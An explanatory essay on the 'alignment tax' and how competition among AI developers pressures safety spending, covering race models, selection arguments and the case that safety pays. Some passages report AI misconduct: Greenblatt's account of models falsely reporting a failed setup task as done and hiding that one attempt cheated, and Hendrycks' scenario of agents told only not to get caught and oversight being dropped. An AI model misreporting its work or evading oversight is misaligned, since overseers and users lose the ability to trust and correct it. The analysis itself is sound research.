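# The Alignment Tax and Competition Among AI Developers

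## What an alignment tax is and how the argument from competition runs

An alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one of the same kind. Here, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Much of the loss never shows up in a budget. The idea matters to AI safety because several companies are competing to build the most capable systems, and a company that accepts this loss may fall behind rivals that avoid it.

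With no alignment tax, an aligned system does everything an unaligned one does, at the same cost and with no delay, so nobody has a reason to skip alignment. With a total tax, alignment makes the system useless, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real cases probably lie somewhere between. A tax well short of total can still be more than anyone will accept. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a proposal to build nothing beyond the AI of 2010, which many developers would ignore because the benefits of going further are so large. The tax can also fall below zero, which is usually called a negative tax. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the phrase "alignment subsidy" for the case in which a system's compliance with the law spares its developer and users enough legal liability to outweigh the expense.

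The idea of an alignment tax goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), he argued that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, takes extra code and testing and rules out many of the quickest ways of working. He guessed that this would add 50% to development time, or two years if that is less. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, popularized the term. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) then applied it to machine-learning experiments at the AI company Anthropic, where it came to mean, more narrowly, the points a model loses on standard tests once researchers have made it better behaved.

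### Three kinds of tax

Most of the examples come from large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, and a few terms for how they are trained recur throughout. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, chiefly text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but is not specifically trained to help the user. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on narrower data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly.

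Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the costs of alignment work into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples come mainly from InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions.

A performance tax is capability lost through alignment. If the unaligned model scores Z at some skill and the aligned one scores Z′, which is lower, the difference is the tax on that skill. The first InstructGPT lost ground on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data back into the fine-tuning. (Leike also proposes restating such losses as the extra computing needed to make them good.)

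A development tax is the staff, computing and data that go into aligning a system. For InstructGPT this meant writing the RLHF software, hiring and managing the people who labelled the answers, and paying researchers. Leike puts the total at 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, a guess he calls pretty rough. He adds that most of this cost does not depend on the model's size, so the same effort would have aligned a model ten times larger.

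A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between finishing a pretrained model and having a version aligned well enough to use. The steps run one after another, from collecting prompts to the last round of human evaluation, and each needs debugging. These steps took about nine months for GPT-3. Reusing code and data had cut that to about three months by the time Leike wrote. He did not expect the saving to last, because more capable models will at some point need alignment methods that don't exist yet.

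Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had drawn a similar distinction based on how a system compares with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. A performance tax reduces performance-competitiveness, a development tax reduces cost-competitiveness, and a time-to-deployment tax reduces date-competitiveness. The two schemes differ on running costs. Kokotajlo counts them under cost, but Leike's development tax covers only making the system, so in Leike's scheme an aligned model that needs more computing per answer has a loss of performance.

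Kokotajlo adds that the kind of alignment tax that matters most depends on the kind of competition, and he sketches three futures. In the first, AI systems at some threshold improve so fast that whoever crosses it gains control of events. A project whose system would be twice as capable at half the price, but which needs another 100 days, loses. In the second, AI agents take over the world economy across several decades with nobody in command. Timing hardly matters there, and the designs that combine high performance with low cost spread furthest. In the third, a few factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the one with the cleverest AI advisers wins, whatever those advisers cost. The same safety method can therefore be acceptable in one future and ruinous in another. Kokotajlo's example is training an AI to avoid having large effects on the world, which would be a tolerable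 handicap in most commercial work but a crippling one for an adviser to a head of state.

The performance tax hardly matters for some uses of AI. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research, where the results are meant to be shared and the systems don't have to win customers. If such research for a new model would cost 1 percent of the model's development budget without the tax, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to 11 percent, which a developer might well accept. Delay would still be a problem, because alignment research is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

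### The wider safety cost

The alignment tax is only part of a careful developer's safety cost, which also includes safeguards against misuse and security against theft. Developers add safeguards, such as filters that block help with weapons, because a system that does exactly what its user intends can still do great harm when the user intends harm. They must also protect the model from theft, since a thief could discard all of these precautions.

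Writers often do not keep these costs separate. Leike counts the restrictions on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as a performance tax. They got in the way of some legitimate uses, but on the terms above they are mostly safeguards against misuse. Askell and colleagues define an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, which makes refusing dangerous requests part of alignment, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds the cost of keeping a system within the law. Figures for "the alignment tax" from different sources may therefore measure different things. The distinction matters to anyone asking whether alignment itself will become unaffordable, but hardly matters to a developer worried about its rivals, because all its safety costs come out of the same budget and schedule.

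### The argument in five premises

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. The letter, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure". The title of an Axios article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), summed up the signatories' position.

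In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two developers can each invest in safety or skip it. A developer that skips it wins the market if its rival invests, and avoids losing the market if its rival skips it too. Both therefore skip it, even if neither is reckless or ignorant, and end up with less safety than either wanted.

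Written out, the argument has five premises, and each raises a question to which the discussion returns.

1. Safety costs something, in capability, money or time. This is a matter of measurement: how much capability safety training removes, and how much delay, computing and withheld products add. If the total is zero or negative, the argument stops here.
2. Rivals can skip the cost. They can do so only while no law prevents them, so the question is whether mandatory minimum standards can bind every serious competitor, including those abroad.
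3. Skipping it brings an advantage. That does not follow from the first premise alone, since customers may prefer the safer product by enough to repay its cost. The case that safety work pays for itself is chiefly an attack on this step.
4. The advantage decides who leads, or who survives. A small handicap may cost a company a few customers or the whole market. Which it is depends on when competition punishes costly safety, and on whether a developer with a lead can afford to spend some of it.
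5. The harm falls largely on others. A developer that expected to bear the full damage would have its own reason to pay for safety. Other industries offer the nearest evidence, because competing firms there have also been able to pass risks on to other people.

If all five hold, developers will build unsafe systems even when they know the risk and would rather not take it.

The fifth premise needs some care, because a global catastrophe would also harm the people who run AI companies. But a company that wins the race keeps most of the profit and suffers only a small share of the harm from a worldwide disaster. A developer that expects its rival to build the unsafe system anyway may also conclude that holding back would not make the world any safer.

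Formal models usually assume some of these premises. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author in which each developer divides its spending between safety and performance. Spending on safety determines the probability of a disaster, and spending on performance determines the developer's standing against its rivals. A model of this kind can show how developers would respond if, for example, computing became cheaper, but it cannot show that safety and performance compete for the same money, because it assumes they do.

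The argument is not that competition always makes products less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competitive pressure as one route to catastrophe, but lists liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems among the things that can change the outcome. Leike points out that even a monopolist would dislike a high alignment tax, because weaker models are worth less to customers and every day of delay means lost sales. Competition adds the threat of losing those customers to another developer.

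### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's main contribution, apart from spreading the term, was to distinguish two remedies. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* traces the distinction to a talk he gave in 2020. One remedy is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already want to use or advancing algorithms that are easier to align.

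Christiano's essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* makes the same division, calling the two kinds of solution social and technical, and attaches rough numbers to it. He measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. If safe systems are fully efficient, society does not need to coordinate. If they are less efficient, people who invest in unsafe systems get richer faster than everyone else, and something must hold them back: an informal preference among engineers for safer projects, an international agreement, or one cautious project so far ahead that it can keep its lead despite being inefficient.

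Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society could handle a gap of 10 percent between safe and unsafe systems, but that it probably could not handle a tenfold gap. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investors by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. He does not show his calculation, but multiplying annual growth of 3.5 percent, or a return on capital of 7 percent, by ten and compounding it for ten years gives about the same range (e^3.5 ≈ 33 and e^7 ≈ 1,100). At that rate, even a tiny amount of unsafe investment would soon matter. He concludes that researchers gain more by raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10 percent to 90 percent than from 1 percent to 10 percent, and that the last few percentage points are not worth pursuing, since social measures can probably make up for them.

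### Three views

Views on the argument fall into three camps. The first holds that even a modest alignment tax puts a developer at a decisive disadvantage, because rivals are closely matched and customers can easily switch. The second, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* defends, holds that the benefits of alignment increasingly make up for the tax, so a self-interested developer would invest in safety anyway. The third holds that the tax on aligning systems far more capable than people will be too large for any developer to bear and still compete.

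In support of the first camp, Leike writes that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive for models that software developers rent over the internet and can easily replace. Christiano thought a 10 percent tax was manageable, but the two claims don't directly conflict. Leike is describing a market in which nobody enforces a common standard, while Christiano is asking what a society could cope with if it resisted competitive pressure.

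The camps may also have different stages of the technology in mind. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt 2024) defines the tax at each level of capability as the ratio of what safety requires to what developers have spent on capability. Some problems need solving only once, as error-correcting codes largely solved the problem of noisy signals, and for these the ratio falls as the technology grows. Others, such as computer security, keep returning in new forms. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a dangerous technology to start low, peak while the safety research is unfinished, and then settle at some lasting level. If he is right, the tax could be small or negative on present models and very large later. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to meet the tax. A maximum of 0.1 percent would be fairly easy to meet, while a maximum of a thousand times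 the spending on capability would take "very serious coordination". A sudden rise would be harder to meet than a slow one, since almost all new work might have to go into safety for a time after a jump in capability.

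## The case that competition makes a modest cost decisive

The first view draws on Leike's remark, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, that a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive. Such a tax could mean using extra computing to generate a second answer to one request in ten, which would make the aligned model 10 percent more expensive to run for the same results. Leike thinks this could lose the developer a lot of customers in the long run.

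Leike's one piece of market evidence is that DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, was less widely adopted than those competitors. He calls this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. The 10 percent figure is his judgment of how sensitive customers are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the similarly hedged claim that firms which spend heavily on reducing risk may lose ground, and that holding a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

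Investors add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and need steadily better models to justify them. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Valuations and spending on this scale make losing any customers more expensive, though the figures don't measure how many a 10 percent handicap would drive away.

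### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

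A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has chosen safety s, and the runner-up, whose capability is lower by the amount of the lead, has two options:

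- It can overtake. To make up the lead it must take fewer precautions than the leader, with safety just under s − lead. It then wins the race, and its expected payoff is about s − lead.
- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.

The runner-up stays behind as long as overtaking pays no better than losing:

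s − lead ≤ (1 − e) × s

e × s ≤ lead

s ≤ lead / e

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the highest level the leader can sustain is s = min(1, lead/e). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also obtain it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* as a limiting case of a more general model. They add that the runner-up's safety will be (1 − e) times the leader's. When the lead is smaller than e, this puts the runner-up just behind the leader, and the leader would lose if it took any further precautions.

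With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, it can sustain 0.4. If the leader tried for 0.6 in this second case, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4, while losing would give it only 0.3. The runner-up would therefore overtake, so the leader's extra care would cause a less careful rival to win.

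In this model, complete safety takes up one unit of capability, so a leader can sustain it only with a lead of at least e. If complete safety instead takes up k units, the score becomes c − k × s, the runner-up can overtake by giving up only lead/k of safety, and the same steps lead to s = min(1, lead/(e × k)). The leader can then sustain complete safety only if its lead is at least e × k.

A modest performance penalty can therefore be decisive, because what matters is its size relative to the lead. Suppose that complete safety reduces performance by 10 percent and e = 1. A leader that is 10 percent ahead can sustain complete safety, but one that is 2 percent ahead can sustain a safety level of only 0.2.

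The rule also applies to leads measured in time. If complete safety takes six months and e = 0.5, a lead of only three months is enough. The runner-up could overtake the leader only by halving its own safety, and a 50% chance of winning is worth no more to it than certainly losing to a safe rival.

The result is harshest when no team has a lead. The sustainable level of safety is then zero for any e above zero, so even teams that hardly mind losing abandon all their precautions, because the smallest cut in safety wins the race. Every team in the model knows the danger, and the winner cannot push the harm onto others, since a disaster wipes out everything it hoped to gain. The race to the bottom therefore does not depend on the last of the five premises set out earlier, that the harm falls largely on other people.

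### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues go on to average the risk over many possible races. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking, because teams will often be further apart than any cut in safety could make up. They also vary what the teams know. Their formulas give these average probabilities of disaster for some sample values:

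| Teams | e | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in all of these cases. When capabilities are public, a larger field tends to leave a smaller gap between the top two teams. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger matters to the team only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

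The exception is that extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble under these conditions and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

A crowded field is also dangerous in later models, but for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. In markets above a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

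Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much of their computing to put into making models more capable, and each new lab makes the others race harder. In the main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. One lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The numbers are illustrative, since Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and sets the labs' sensitivity to competition so that they choose the speed he assumed.

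Armstrong and colleagues report what they call a surprising result: teams are safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. When enmity is strong, teams are at least as safe knowing only their own capability as knowing everyone's. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But the last two rows of the table show that teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own when enmity is low and skill matters little, an exception the paper's abstract omits.

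Emery-Xu and colleagues narrow the finding further by adding luck to the original model, in which the highest score always wins. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting corners, and teams that know they are far behind have little reason to take risks. As decisiveness falls toward zero, teams stop taking risks altogether, so safety collapses between evenly matched teams only if tiny differences decide the winner.

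Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public view, the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own satellite program. Soviet boasts about missile production, which nobody could check, also backfired. The Americans believed they were far behind, and by 1961 they had built 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the cases concern the pace of weapons programs more than the precautions taken in them.

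### One-off costs and costs to growth

In these models, the race ends on a single day. AI companies have so far competed for years over successive generations of AI systems, and in that kind of competition it matters a great deal whether safety lowers a developer's capability once or slows its growth.

Suppose two developers start level on some measure of capability. One grows fourfold a year, and the other, because of its safety work, grows by a factor of 4 to the power 0.9, or about 3.5. After t years the careful developer is behind by a factor of 4 to the power 0.1t, which is about 1.5 after three years and 4 after ten. If safety work instead reduces its capability by 10 percent once, and it then grows fourfold a year like its rival, it is still 10 percent behind after ten years.

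At fourfold annual growth, a one-off loss of 10 percent puts a developer about four weeks behind and keeps it there. A developer whose growth exponent is 10 percent lower falls about five more weeks behind each year, and is a full year behind after ten years. A company might tolerate a constant four-week delay indefinitely, but a growing delay would eventually exceed any fixed lead.

Fine-tuning a finished model is closer to a one-off cost, even though the developer repeats it for each new model. Keeping AI systems out of the company's own research, or permanently moving its best researchers to safety work, is more likely to slow growth. The performance tax on AI systems that do alignment research falls in between. Leike notes that if that tax rises sharply from one generation to the next, the losses compound.

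A one-off loss can also slow a company's later growth. Losing customers leaves less revenue for training the next model. Losing time could also slow growth once AI does the research, as Rodriguez (2026) argues in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A company that pauses for a month today lets its rivals get about a month ahead. If a rival's AI could do all of its research, thousands of copies working around the clock might make several months' progress in that month and improve as they worked, so the gap would grow. Rodriguez adds that nobody knows what would happen if AI took over all AI research.

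The arithmetic assumes that the slower developer learns nothing from the faster one. The gap between them won't grow without limit if the slower developer can copy published methods or hire the people who know them.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* without assuming a prize or a finish line. The paper relies on three conditions for natural selection formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions aren't limited to living things. AI systems vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. They resemble earlier systems because developers build on old models and imitate successful competitors. The more useful or efficient systems spread faster because they get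 more users.

He then considers which practices would spread. Some companies will instruct their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones will only tell them not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can and can sometimes also profit from breaking the law, so it can come out ahead even if it rarely breaks it. Companies also have a reason to drop human oversight. After months without a mistake, checking an AI system's work looks like a waste of money, and companies that keep doing it have higher costs than companies that stop. Successful companies grow and others copy them, so constraints weaken across the industry without anyone having planned it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the further example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

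Given enough generations, systems with a small advantage can become the majority. If weakly constrained systems start as 1 percent of all systems and spread 10 percent faster per generation than the rest, they become the majority after 49 generations. For animals that could take centuries, but Hendrycks expects generations of AI systems to pass far more quickly, eventually in minutes. He concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build safe systems, because others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

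Hendrycks offers a short history of AI as evidence that competition has already reduced safety. At each step, developers accepted less transparency in exchange for more performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and how it chose its moves was much harder to follow. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to give bomb-making instructions.

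That is a fair account of transparency, but it is weak evidence about a modest alignment tax. A program that can only play chess is not an aligned version of ChatGPT. The move to machine learning also improved performance enormously, so it shows that developers will give up a good deal of transparency for a very large benefit, but not what they would give up for a 10 percent gain.

Selection also favors traits that the people choosing AI systems can see and reward. If customers and courts notice and punish lawbreaking, the law-abiding agent may spread faster. Hendrycks expects usefulness to help a system spread, but he points out that merely appearing useful helps too, and that a good deceiver is hard to catch. So the argument is most persuasive where buyers and authorities cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Hendrycks also accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could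 suppress the competition that selection depends on.

### Where the result could fail

The Armstrong model has a single prize, and the runner-up gets nothing except whatever it values in a rival's success. Writers in Lawfare dispute this picture. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that AI products show few of the network effects (where each new user makes a product more valuable to the others) that would let the first company keep its market. They also point out that rivals quickly copy what a leader learns. In the model, copying makes winning less valuable, which lowers e, but it also shortens leads, which lowers the safety a leader can sustain.

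Developers could agree to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the pledge covers half the profits and each team values donated money 80 percent as much as money it keeps. By their formula, this lowers an enmity of 1 to about 0.56. With a lead of 0.2, the sustainable level of safety rises from 0.2 to 0.36 if everyone trusts the winner to pay.

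Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot wait to see what its rivals do, reward their restraint or match their cuts in safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that this rules out coordination over time. In their own model, two firms that watch and trust each other do eventually stop. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that timing can even reverse the usual effect of competition, since firms may wait to learn from a rival's experience. By contrast, in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

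In the model, safety and speed trade off one for one for every precaution, but real precautions probably vary in value. If a few that barely slow a team down remove most of the risk, even a slim lead leaves time for most of the safety that matters. If customers prefer the safer product, safety raises a team's score, and competition no longer pushes teams to cut it.

No one punishes a team for cutting corners on safety. A runner-up that overtakes the leader by dropping its precautions keeps the whole prize unless a disaster occurs. Fines or lawsuits would make overtaking this way less attractive, and an enforced minimum safety standard would stop teams from going below it.

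The result also depends on how bad the teams think a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause, and allows losing control to be worse than winning is good. When losing control is bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. The Armstrong model can represent the same belief as a low e. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −C, then e = 1/(1 + C) on the model's scale. A team that considers disaster four times as bad as winning is good has an e of 0.2, and a leader facing such a rival can sustain full safety with a lead of only a fifth of its cost. But Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, and in the Armstrong model a team with no lead can't sustain any safety, even when e is 0.2.

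## The case that safety work pays for itself

In the race models, precautions always lower a developer's score. Proponents of the second view reject that assumption for at least some safety work. If alignment makes a system more capable or easier to sell, a developer that skips it falls behind, and competition favors safety.

### The negative-tax argument

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that companies will keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers advise. A developer that cares nothing for safety has no particular reason to adopt an alignment method just because it carries no alignment tax. But it would have to adopt one that improved its product, because its rivals would. The best outcome the post describes is a technique that removes the existential risk from AI and adds so much capability that nobody could compete without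 it.

Its main example is RLHF, which makes models less likely to produce toxic or dangerous answers and also makes them much better at tasks and conversation. All the major AI companies use it, including some that seem to care little about alignment. The post also cites a 2022 finding by Anthropic that alignment training improved large models and reduced capability only in smaller ones. Another example is o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The post credits its fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to a training method that rewards each step of the reasoning. But as one commenter pointed out, OpenAI doesn't say in its documentation whether it trained o1 that way.

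The post calls its idea speculative and says that RLHF probably won't scale to much more capable systems. It accepts that developers will still have to choose between a little more performance and a little more alignment. But it claims that a good technique can improve the whole range of choices, so that the aligned system is better in both performance and alignment than its unaligned counterpart.

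The size of the tax depends on what that counterpart is. One commenter argued that if the people rating a model's answers rewarded helpfulness and ignored harm, the model would lose no capability and might gain some, since users often complain about refusals. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers would pay $100 for a base model, $150 for one trained only to help, and $145 for one trained both to help and to refuse dangerous requests. The tax on the last model is minus $45 relative to the base model and $5 relative to the model trained only to help. A rival that wants to cut corners will sell the $150 model rather than the base model, so only the $5 matters to the argument from competition.

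The post's reply was that refusals are a small part of what RLHF does. This supports the claim of a large gain over the base model, but a rival can get most of that gain without the refusals. The increase from $100 to $150 comes from alignment, while the drop to $145 comes mostly from a safeguard against misuse. So the alignment tax is negative here, but the safeguard still has a cost.

Opportunity cost raises a similar problem. If $10 million of alignment work brings in $12 million, but the same money spent on making the model faster would have brought in $15 million, the alignment work has still cost the developer $3 million. The authors reply that alignment may sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a capability. They also accept another commenter's point that useful alignment research doesn't by itself make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. Even if alignment work raised the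 value of every product on the market, the quickest way to build very powerful AI could still be unsafe.

### Who would pay for safety

The gain in usability is the easiest to see. Base models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you", as Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He considers the usability tax strongly negative for most purposes, and reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, though this comparison leaves out the effect of content restrictions. Users benefit, and the developer captures part of that benefit in sales. Buyers soon notice whether a model does what they asked, even if they know nothing about alignment.

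Reliability matters more once people leave AI systems to work alone for hours. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He had one AI set up some new machines with a script, and it reported that the task was done even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. Another AI merged several attempts at a problem without clearly flagging that one had cheated to get its high score, although it admitted this at once when he asked.

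A customer who pays for hours of unsupervised work would benefit from a model without these habits, and so would a developer that uses its own models for research. But customers must discover the failure before they can prefer a more honest product. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 percent chance that such behavior would greatly diminish in work like his within a year, but he expected it to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check. In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" objected to the post's mood but didn't dispute any of its specific claims.

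Companies may pay more for safety than individuals do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that "businesses value trust and reliability". He argued that consumer companies tend to depend on their users' attention, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Kahn reports that independent tests supported this view. This commercial advantage depends on buyers seeing that a model is safer, or at least believing it.

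Anthropic's sales don't show how much of its success comes from safety. In 2025 it reported $3.1 billion in revenue from selling access to its models through software interfaces, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI. But Kahn attributes its success with businesses largely to better performance at the work they care about, especially coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for its code, and Microsoft chose it for some tasks because it was better with spreadsheets and presentations. Anthropic executives reply that reliability and safety are practically inseparable. If they are right, sales figures can't separate the two, and a rival could win the same customers by working on reliability alone.

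The company that pays for safety may also not be the one that profits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value its spending adds. That is a particular problem for alignment, since the provider does most of the training that determines how a model behaves.

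Preventing accidents saves a developer money only if the people harmed could make it pay. Otherwise, the benefit goes to those who would have been harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, for example, the victim suffers harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. Liability can work even if buyers notice nothing, but a court has to establish what happened and who was responsible. Even if courts could always do that, they could not make a company pay for a disaster that destroyed it.

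In *Want to win the AGI race*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) argues that public pressure could also reward safety work. He asks whether anyone would let a company deploy a system widely thought to have a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. He expects the public, the press and governments to react as they did to COVID-19, when a society that had seemed indifferent in February 2020 went into lockdown within weeks. A developer would then need a convincing alignment method before it could sell its most powerful systems, and the first to have one could win the race. He argues that the method would be extremely valuable even if this happened in only half of possible futures.

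In this case, regulators and the public have to be able to see that a system is safe, and they may impose safety on buyers who would do without it. The argument is therefore directed more at the premise that rivals can skip safety work than at the premise that skipping it would give them an advantage. It also depends on outsiders being able to tell a real solution from a convincing imitation. Aschenbrenner accepts that the public response may be incompetent. He also says companies may keep valuable alignment methods secret, in which case safety could pay for itself at one company without spreading to the others.

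### The race to the top

Amodei's stated aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top, and it depends heavily on recruitment.

In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

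Anthropic gains researchers this way until its rivals adopt X too. It then loses that advantage, but the practice has spread across the industry. A company could even attract researchers with precautions that no customer would notice. The candidates have to know about X, though, and care enough about it to turn down another offer. Many of them can probably judge a technical practice better than customers can, but they can't judge what a company keeps secret.

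In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said his company would do the same. His quick response fits the pattern, but recruitment may have had nothing to do with it, since both companies were also under public pressure.

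Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and describes the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He also concedes that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field. He thinks the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. His evidence is Anthropic's record, which he says validates the strategy even though the company has made many mistakes. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, safety did not pay for itself on those occasions, at least in the short run, and the company needed some other reason to choose it.

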